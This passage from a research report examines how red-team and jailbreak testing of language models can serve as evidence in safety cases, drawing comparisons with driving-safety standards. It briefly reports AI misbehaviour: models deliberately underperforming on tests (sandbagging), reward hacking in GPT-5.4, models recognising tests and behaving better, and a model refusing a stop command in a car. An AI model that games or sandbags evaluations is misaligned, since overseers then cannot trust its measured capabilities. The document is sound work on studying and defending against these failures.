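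In a typical setup, one language model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, the model under test replies, and a judge, often a third model, decides whether each reply is harmful. A prompt that gets a harmful answer despite the safeguards is called a jailbreak. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that answers every request. This model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances without seeing any replies, so the prompts form a random sample. Adaptive tools instead rewrite the prompts that came closest to working, as the optimiser in run one did with near misses.

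### A model that cannot do the harm

An inability argument is an argument that a model could not cause a particular harm even without safeguards. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute wrote a template for such an argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

The developer in the template wants to show that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It breaks the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer tests at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is weaker for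 a model than for a person, because a model may do well at tasks people find hard and badly at tasks they find easy.

The developer then picks proxy tasks for each scenario. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver finds a string of characters hidden in a target system. Ideally, people at each skill level attempt the same exercises, and their scores serve as the thresholds.

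Red-team results are evidence for the lowest-level claim in the argument, that the model scored no higher than the apprentice. The evaluators search for the setup in which the model performs best by varying the prompts, giving it tools such as a web browser, and training it further on worked examples.

Suppose that apprentices solve 20 of 40 tasks. The model solves 9 with a simple prompt, 13 with a better one, 17 with tools and 18 after further training. If any setup had reliably solved more than 20, the claim that the model does no better than apprentices would be false. A best score of 18 supports the claim only if real attackers could not get the model to solve many more tasks than the evaluators did, and three more would refute it.

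Goemans and colleagues call this problem underelicitation. They recommend that evaluators continue until spurious failures stop appearing and further work brings diminishing returns. But scores also level off when evaluators run out of ideas, just as an optimiser stuck on crossings at noon stops finding smaller gaps. Two of the template's defeaters concern attackers who know more than the evaluators. One is that some people keep their improvements secret, and the other is that a state may have better training data, such as a private database of vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds conservatively to allow for both.

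A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. They expected further training on worked examples to give some protection, though it can fail if the examples are poor. In 2026, Kaur wrote that the problem is no longer hypothetical, citing research in which models strategically underperformed on tests.

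The template contains no figure for acceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues thought that tying test scores to a numerical risk threshold would suggest a rigour nobody had yet achieved. For attacks unlike any known ones, no proxy task exists, so the developer has to rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument based on "red lines", capabilities a model must not have, but does not claim that the argument would be enough even for near-term systems.

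An inability argument also stops holding as models improve. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to its "high" risk threshold, and Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for a new model. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

### From red-team hours to estimated risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer argues that its safeguards keep the expected harm the model adds below a threshold T. The safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and replies, account bans, and daily patching of known jailbreaks.

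The developer measures the safeguards by how long people take to get around them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Red-team members then work through the requests in any order, trying to get useful answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. For each member, the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent.

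Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves accounts open and adds time to a member's total whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The developer combines the curves and extends them to cover longer attempts.

An "uplift model" converts hours into risk. Let a be the number of serious attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people persist, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected annual harm is

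R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk the model adds. Experts estimate p(t) for the world without the model, and capability tests help them estimate it for the unprotected model. To get it for the protected model, the developer delays the unprotected model's curve by the time spent on evasion:

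p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per week with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. In other words, the novice makes the same progress as with the unprotected model, but later.

As an invented example, suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Half of them give up after ten weeks and half after 30. With strong safeguards, each week's worth of requests takes two extra weeks of evading the safeguards, so 30 weeks of effort bring only ten weeks of progress. Weaker safeguards add one week for each week's worth of requests.

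| | Success after 10 weeks | Success after 30 weeks | Expected harm per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.5% | $30 million | – |
| Unprotected model | 1% | 5% | $300 million | $270 million |
| Strong safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | $55 million | $25 million |
| Weaker safeguards | 0.3% | 2% | $115 million | $85 million |

If T is $50 million, the strong safeguards pass and the weaker ones fail. But the developer can estimate the evasion time only from the red team's results. If real attackers are twice as fast, the developer could report $25 million when the true figure is $85 million.

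Much of the safety case therefore concerns the red team. Its members should be more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, earn large sums for getting past the safeguards, and own no shares in the company. The developer must not train the safeguards on the red team's prompts except through ordinary patching, because the safeguards might learn to stop only that team. The braking car's developer faced the same danger when it retrained the detector on images from the simulator.

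Finding a jailbreak does not by itself refute this argument, though it would refute an absolute claim such as "nobody can get a harmful answer". Its effect depends on how long it took to find and how many requests it unlocks. A jailbreak that works for a single request may hardly change the curve. A universal jailbreak, which works for any request, is much worse. If it takes five weeks to find, someone who persists for 30 weeks gets 25 weeks of almost unrestricted help.

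A null result is harder to use here. If the red team spends 1,000 hours and fulfils no requests, the curve stays at zero and the developer cannot extrapolate from it. The formula for the failure-free distance would put the success rate below about one per 330 hours with 95% confidence. But that formula assumes that successes arrive independently at a constant rate, and a single universal jailbreak can raise the count from zero to hundreds.

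Automated attacks also make a novice's effort harder to measure. Red-team members may use any tool a novice could get, including other AI models, and software can try prompts while its user sleeps. The uplift model assumes that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. A developer would therefore have to decide how many hours of a novice's effort a $1,000 automated attack is worth.

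The red team keeps working after release, when many more people will be looking for jailbreaks and sharing them. If the estimated risk approaches T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, and the annual risk took three months to cross the threshold. A month's delay was acceptable there because novices needed a long time to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is difficult to make where a few requests are enough to cause harm. They call the uplift model a toy with very uncertain parameters.

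Continued testing fits the usual idea of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system.

### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

A developer may also want to claim that a model seldom deceives or harms ordinary users. Red-teaming can disprove a claim that the model never does so with one example, but it measures how often this happens poorly, because its prompts are unlike those of ordinary users. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison does not show how closely the harmful prompts resemble real attacks.

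Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested an alternative at OpenAI. They took random conversations from an earlier model's users, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a direct prediction of the rate after release. This method is closer to fleet testing than to a search, because real users chose the situations.

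The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

They compared simulated deployment with "Challenging Prompts", a test in OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models). The test uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, so they are a selected set, like the 40 collisions from run one. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulated deployment predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Challenging Prompts was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is some of the most direct evidence that tests chosen for difficulty can be bad at predicting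 how often a system fails, even when every prompt came from a real user.

For GPT-5.4, simulated deployment predicted rates only about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better mainly where rates changed substantially, and those are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way training rewards it. Williams and colleagues found that their method would have revealed this behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release. For GPT-5.4, however, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was probably that the simulation did not reproduce the production environment closely enough. With a perfect reproduction, the largest error in any category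 would have been about 2.5-fold.

The study covered only ChatGPT conversations without file attachments, and excluded business customers and the coding tool Codex. It set its detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000. Misbehaviour that occurs once in a million conversations could easily go undetected, yet it would occur 1,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations. Williams and colleagues still consider adversarial tests crucial for such rare cases. They also suggest that developers publish their predictions in system cards and later report their accuracy, which would let outsiders judge the method by its record.

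### What the published numbers leave out

Kaur's preliminary review covered nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in the nine included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None reported how strongly the trials depended on each other. The models are now old, but the review covers the period when the labs established the practice of publishing safety results.

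Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that the model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. If it counted a prompt whenever at least one of the five was more harmful than a refusal, there could have been four to 20 such responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. A claim about deployment should use the rate per response, because users receive responses, but the report does not provide it.

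The main result reported is usually an attack success rate, the share of red-teaming attempts judged to have elicited harmful behaviour. Kaur points out that this rate depends on the attack method, the rule for judging replies, the assumed attacker and how the tester samples, as well as on the model. People naturally read the rate as a property of the model alone. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, whose 2025 work Kaur summarises, used measurement theory to work out when such rates can be compared across systems, and concluded that the necessary conditions are rarely met.

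A difference in the number of attempts can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one developer reports that 1% of single attempts succeed, and another reports that 20% of prompts succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The second model looks 20 times worse. But if the attempts are independent and all prompts are equally likely to succeed, its success rate per attempt is only 0.22%, less than a quarter of the first model's.

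Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this effect in five small open models, using 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first took only the model's most likely reply, then drew 10,000 random ones. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Most likely reply only | 10,000 random replies |
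|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The larger Llama model looked safer than Qwen in small samples but less safe after 1,000 replies per request. Both rankings are correct, but the one from 1,000 replies matters more when someone can ask thousands of times rather than once.

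The right-hand column also depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if none of the model's replies are harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. Before using such a figure in a safety case, a developer should have people check a sample of the flagged replies.

Even a fair comparison needs more prompts than most benchmarks have. Kaur calculates that if a developer cut a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test using AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

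### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A safety case has to cover far more prompts than any red team can try. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to predict the worst prompts in a large deployment from a small random sample.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt can pass a test and still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. If people send 10,000 such prompts, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single prompt is likely to cause one.

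The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln(−ln p) often rises roughly in a straight line with ln n. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample and extend it.

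Suppose p is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by two thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase does the same, −ln p is 6.1 for n = 10,000, or a probability of about one in 460. The forecast is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts and 6.5% for a million. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no harmful replies could therefore still have good reason not to release the model.

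Jones and colleagues compared this "Gumbel-tail" method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to the whole sample. Their main tests used versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and simulated deployments that mostly had 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

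| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety argument. For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so if the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Overestimating is the safer bias, but the method still underestimates too often for a developer to use one forecast as an upper limit.

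To save computing time, these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any reply that contained the keyword, which is closer to what an attacker wants. The average error in that test was only 0.17, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

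The forecasts can also help with planning red-teaming. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts led to the correct choice in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was correct more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts led to the correct choice 79% of the time.

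All this assumes that the sample and the deployment contain the same mix of prompts. That assumption fails if an attacker learns from each refusal, or if a developer adds an adaptive search's best prompts to the sample. Jones and colleagues also tested only deployments up to 1,000 times larger than their samples. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked that it stays straight that far.

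Later work has mostly improved the measurement of individual prompts. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which earlier helped estimate the car's crash rate. They add a "steering" vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then correct for this by counting each reply less the more likely the steering made it. This method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model.

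Angell and colleagues also show that the estimated risk for a prompt can change greatly when the prompt is reworded. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to create a jailbreak. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19%, so a developer who had tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk. Forecasting works better with estimates for many wordings. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70% quite accurately.

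*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also focuses on precise estimates for individual rare events, which it obtains by sampling a model's internal activations. It treats the forecasts of Jones and colleagues as better suited to predicting when failures will appear at scale. A developer needs both estimates and forecasts, because a forecast can only be as good as the estimates it extends.

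### Confidence in the whole argument

Red-team results are a small part of a safety case, and doubts about the other parts accumulate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 method to the cyber template. They examined a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold to support the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

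If the components are independent, the confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. With seven components, the developer needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the components may depend on each other, the developer can add up the doubts instead, and seven doubts of 0.7% also leave about 95%. An argument with 30 components would need 99.8% in each to reach the same overall confidence.

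Actual confidence is likely to be much lower. To illustrate the method, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60% confidence that monitoring detects an attack within a day, and 90% and 80% for two further steps. Even if everything else were certain, multiplying these figures would give only 43%. A developer can raise confidence in a claim by supporting it with several independent arguments, only one of which has to hold. Two red teams that use the same attack software and judge would not count as independent.

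They also tried to estimate how likely the template's eight defeaters were to hold. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played experts from different fields and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. The final estimates for seven defeaters were between 62% and 73%, including evaluators choosing easy tests under commercial pressure (66%) and attackers having better data than the evaluators (73%). The estimate was 19% for the eighth, that a scheming model could get around the protection that further training gives against sandbagging.

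The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the exercise, but they could still be inaccurate because fifty copies of one model share its blind spots, much as repeated test campaigns share those of their simulator. The estimates also apply to a template that a real developer would have improved before relying on it. They are more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first, which is one of the uses Barrett and colleagues intend.

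The same paper divides defeaters into three types, which call for different responses when they apply to a red-team result. A new jailbreak is evidence against the claim itself, so the developer has to change the safeguards or the claim. If the judge misread the replies, the developer can grade them again. If the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, grading the log again would not help, because the log may be accurate but still be weak evidence of how the model behaves in deployment.

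Developers have trouble finding such problems in their own argument because they want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers" who attack the argument rather than the model. They also cite a study in which 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases.

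The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards provide some of this guidance, including advice on recruiting, paying and equipping a red team. In the five steps as Clymer and colleagues apply them, a developer specifies the attacker and the harm, describes the safeguards, tests them before and after release, and assembles the evidence into an argument. But the calculation that converts red-team hours into expected harm comes from the uplift model, which Clymer and colleagues built because they knew of no systematic way to turn safeguard tests into usable risk estimates. A developer who follows the five steps may therefore still have to decide without guidance how much weight to give a discovered jailbreak or a null result.

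Kaur proposes a form that developers would fill in before using a null result in a safety case. They would give the number of independent trials, what counts as one trial, and the two detection rates, q₁ and q₀, that determine the weight of a null result. Finally, they would state the strongest claim the test supports. A null result on AdvBench's 520 prompts, for example, might support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate on similar prompts is below 0.57%. For harms too rare for any feasible benchmark, developers would have to name the other evidence they are relying on.

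## What guidance language-model safety cases lack

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides how much is enough. The driving standards are an obvious model because they already cover machine learning and failures that occur without a malfunction.

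The table compares the two fields on seven points. A gap is partial if published examples or existing practice address part of it, and total if nothing in use addresses any of it.

| Point | Driving | Nearest language-model equivalent | Gap | Where driving guidance is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to argue about undiscovered failures | ISO 21448's objective for unknown hazardous scenarios | Example safety cases that extrapolate from red-team results or rely on monitoring | Partial | How to estimate what remains |
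| Acceptance criterion turned into a test target | ISO 21448's acceptance criteria and validation targets | Limits on harm or incidents | Partial | Which level of risk is acceptable |
| Description of the space searched | The ODD and standard scenario categories | Each test's own list of harms and attack types | Partial | How much coverage is enough |
| Rule for repaired failures | A return to hazard identification and design, then new tests | Patching, with some limits on training against the red team | Partial | How many new tests a repair needs |
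| Measure of the search's own power | None | Kaur's proposed detection rates | Total | The whole question |
| Indicators after release, tied to claims | UL 4600's SPIs | Monitoring, sometimes with a threshold | Partial | Which thresholds to set |
| Independent assessment | UL 4600's assessor | Outside organisations that test models | Partial | How to weigh search results |

The only total gap is the one that driving cannot fill.

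### What there is to copy

Under ISO 21448, a developer whose search finds no hazardous scenarios must still argue that the residual risk from unknown ones is acceptable. Safety cases for language models seldom make this argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises them for presenting a system as safe because the developer cannot find problems at deployment. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one step in the argument for its safety.

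Some examples do address undiscovered failures. In one by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer extrapolates from its red team's results and keeps the team working after release. But *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) notes that research on safety cases for general-purpose AI has focused almost exclusively on large-scale risks from unacceptable capabilities. Undiscovered everyday failures, such as wrong advice about a drug dose, probably get even less attention.

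ISO 21448 also connects acceptable risk to a test target, but it lets the developer set the level and allows qualitative criteria, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. For automation level 3 and above, the standard suggests dividing a whole-vehicle limit into component targets, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds the standard vague about how to do this. UL 4600 lets the author of the safety case define what "safe" means, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains.

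UL 4600's recommendation to add up the risks of the whole product, as well as judging each one separately, would transfer easily to language-model safety cases. If a language model has 20 categories of harm, each just below a limit of one serious incident a year, it could cause almost 20 serious incidents a year.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) discuss an early Google DeepMind framework in which a safety case must show that the number of incidents stays below a prescribed level. They consider any number above zero highly undesirable for the gravest harms. They suggest that counting how often a safeguard has to intervene is one way to make sense of such a limit.

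A developer needs to know how often safeguards fail together. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both, but if the filters use the same underlying model and share half of their misses, one in 200 gets past both.

Language-model testers define the space they search with lists they write themselves. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) divides the risks of agents, which are language models that can use tools, into five dimensions and 16 subcategories. Experts write seven complete seed scenarios for each family of scenarios. A language model expands these into 100 candidates per subcategory, and a filter leaves 67, or 1,072 in total. An assessor can see from such a list which kinds of risk a test left out. But because every subcategory has the same number of scenarios, however common it is in real use, the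 share of scenarios an agent fails is not its failure rate in real use.

*SIRAJ* (2025) goes further by aiming for diversity in the harmful outcomes, the sources of risk and the sequences of actions that lead to harm. This helps keep a search from returning to dusk 28 times. A standard list of categories, like the one for driving scenarios, would also let an assessor compare two developers' searches.

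After a repair, a developer following ISO 21448 has to look for new hazards, such as unnecessary braking. The equivalent for a language model is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. Kaur mentions XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts for measuring this. After each jailbreak patch, a developer could run such a test and have people who have not seen the patch try new attacks. Neither field specifies how many new attacks or crossings are enough.

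Monitoring after release should be easier for a language model than for a car. A company that hosts its model can search the model's conversations, whereas a car may never record a pedestrian it failed to detect. Developers mainly lack a link between a metric and a claim. Clymer and colleagues provide one by requiring the developer to act when the estimated risk approaches a threshold. Automatic review of claims after each software change, as in Wagner and Carlan's framework, matters even more for language models because developers update them often.

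Outside organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute already test language models. Kaur finds that such efforts deal more directly with whether good behaviour generalises than with sample sizes or how well the prompts represent real use. Kaur thinks independent evaluators should judge whether a test's design can support the developer's claim. This role resembles that of a UL 4600 assessor.

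Researchers agree less about whether outsiders should also write an opposing document. McDermid and colleagues see considerable merit in a "risk case", in which a red team argues that the system is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which shares an author with their paper, objects that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases. It adds that the method was originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

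### The weight of a null result

Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 has a rule for how much a search that finds no failures should count as safety evidence. However, UL 4600 covers the reliability of development tools, which could lead a developer to measure how often a search finds a known fault.

New search tools do not settle how much credit a search deserves when it finds no failures. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (2026), a language model writes test scenarios and a simulator runs them. The program then prompts the model for either more scenarios like the current one or scenarios unlike any it has tried. The paper uses the triggering conditions found this way as safety evidence because each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known. ISO 21448 supports that use of a found failure, but it gives no rule for crediting a week-long run that finds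 nothing.

Kaur's method therefore goes further than the driving standards on this point, and car developers could adopt it too. AI laboratories may already have done part of the work. According to Kaur, they routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, but almost none report how often their tests detect it.

### Proposals for transfer

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) to AI systems in general. The ODD would cover the application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Developers would assess risk separately for each intended use, so a model used as both a legal and a medical assistant would need two assessments.

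The proposal helps a developer find hazards, but Khlaaf leaves estimating how often they occur out of scope. In one example, the likelihood that a model's biased answers harm particular groups is "occasional", a category that runs from one in 1,000 to one in ten. This hundredfold range is too wide for a test target.

McDermid and colleagues compare evaluations of a general-purpose model with the car-safety practice of analysing a component before knowing which vehicle it will go into. ISO 21448 has a section on such components. By analogy, an AI laboratory could supply evidence and state the assumptions it depends on, and the company deploying the model could check whether those assumptions hold.

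However, McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor. One car might have a motor for each wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, and the analysis has to allow for every arrangement. They say this is more complex than analysing an actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) applied ISO 21448 directly to language models that control a car. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes the driver's speech and uses a language model to turn it into a command for the vehicle. They gave four models the same 30 spoken commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking.

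Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, but others took many seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second, so even a correct command can come too late. One model refused an instruction to stop, which is a hazard in a car, although refusing is usually the cautious response in a chat.

Feakins and colleagues built a safety argument with a branch for slow responses, based on ISO 21448, and one for value alignment, based on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. They found the available solutions incomplete in both branches. They present their tests as evidence that these failures exist, not as an estimate of how often they occur. They point out that a carmaker using another company's model has little control over its training or access to its technical details, so the carmaker may be unable to produce much of the evidence car safety standards expect.

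Their study shows that ISO 21448 can apply to a language model with a defined job in a vehicle, but it is much less clear that it can apply to a public chatbot. None of these three proposals provides a rule for weighing a search that finds nothing.

### Attacks and deliberate abuse

The scope of ISO 21448 makes it harder to copy for language models. The standard covers misuse by people who trust the system too much, but its definition of misuse excludes use "with the intention to cause harm", and it refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

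Red-teaming of language models covers cases on both sides of this boundary. A patient who believes a wrong drug dose resembles an overconfident driver, so ISO 21448's approach fits, but someone who jailbreaks a model to get ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) is an attacker. The standard therefore helps far more in arguing that a model seldom misbehaves with ordinary users than in arguing that its safeguards stop misuse.

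The exclusion divides the work between standards, but attacks can still have a place in a safety argument. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from hostile surroundings. A jailbreak involves both, because the attacker manipulates the model into giving an answer that helps harm someone else. Khlaaf would treat such a threat as one kind of hazard within a wider safety assessment. Safety cases offer few precedents for this because, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes, they have historically been separate from security cases.

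Testers can also borrow from security practice to make the claim more precise, by specifying the attacker's skill, time, money and access and claiming only that such an attacker will probably fail. They already take this approach when they measure how many hours it takes to get around a safeguard.

A security exercise would also test more of the developer's defences. According to Khlaaf, red-teaming in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, whereas red-teaming a language model usually looks for harmful outputs and is closer to stress testing. A developer could run a campaign without warning its monitoring staff, then record whether they noticed and how long they took to block the accounts involved.

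### Attackers who learn

Attackers switch to a jailbreak because it works, whereas pedestrians' choice of dark coats does not depend on whether a car's camera misses them. A jailbreak that nobody used in January can appear on a forum in February and account for 10,000 requests by March. Multiplying the frequency of a trigger by the probability of failure is then of little use, because January's frequency is almost useless for predicting March's.

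This objection is correct about frequencies, and more traffic data from before the jailbreak's publication would not fix the problem. A developer can instead claim that an attack takes a certain amount of effort, for example that an expert needs at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak. That figure can also change as attackers share methods or get better software. The claim therefore needs an expiry date, and the developer should repeat the search whenever a much stronger attacking model becomes available.

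Kaur's likelihood ratio depends on how well the test represents the danger, even though it does not require a stable frequency of attacks. Kaur notes that a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking test prompts to real use. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to one type of request, which makes up 0.1% of test prompts but half of real requests. A test with 520 independent prompts would have a 59% chance of finding no harmful answers, even though the model fails on half of real requests.

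Adaptation matters much less for misbehaviour that nobody is trying to cause. Ordinary users also change how they use a model, but not to find its failures. The methods for estimating rates from representative traffic still apply to this kind of misbehaviour.

### Models without an operating domain

A driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, but ISO 21448 does not require that domain to be narrow. The standard also applies to fully automated level 5 vehicles, whose ODD ISO lists as "unlimited". The hazards of a level 5 car are still much easier to list than those of a chatbot, because the car only has to drive, while a general-purpose model will respond to almost anything.

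Khlaaf answers the objection with an example from aviation. Authorities certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, and they have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle that could be used for anything. Developers could similarly make a safety claim for one use at a time.

Context also determines which results are acceptable. McDermid and colleagues contrast safety targets of one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours with tests in which jailbreaks succeed tens of percent of the time. But a jailbreak that makes a recipe assistant swear does not need as strict a limit as one that provides ransomware.

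Limiting the claim works only if something keeps the system within the limit. A bank can claim that its assistant answers questions about accounts correctly, but it also needs evidence that the assistant declines questions about medicine. The search should therefore cover questions both inside and outside the limit, as with the driverless car and snow.

Attackers will not keep to a stated use, so for deliberate misuse the developer should instead specify the access that the safety claim covers. For example, the claim might cover text conversations through the developer's own service, with filters on and at most 20,000 requests per account. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without those filters, and the claim no longer applies.

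### Searches that beat almost every model

If a strong search can jailbreak almost any model, a successful jailbreak is only weak evidence that a model is unsafe. For example, if a search campaign jailbreaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.06, and five independent failures to find a jailbreak divide those odds by only 7.6.

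This is a good reason to reject the attack success rate as a measure of safety, but the developer can change what counts as success. Almost every model may give one harmful answer eventually, but fewer may have a universal jailbreak that an attacker can find in 40 hours. Suppose a 40-hour campaign finds such a jailbreak in 60% of unsafe models and 5% of acceptable ones. Finding one would multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by 12, and finding none would divide them by 2.4.

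A developer who chose the definition after seeing the results could make almost any model look good. Kaur wants developers to register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance.

The objection remains valid if every available model is unsafe. In that case, a search that succeeds against all of them is correct, and the developer should not redefine success just so that some of them pass.

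### One campaign as a safety-case entry

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for each model and category of harm. They include the number of trials, the detection rates, how closely related the trials are, how well the test prompts match real traffic, and whether the model responds consistently when someone rewords a request. Another field compares success rates for familiar and unfamiliar types of attack.

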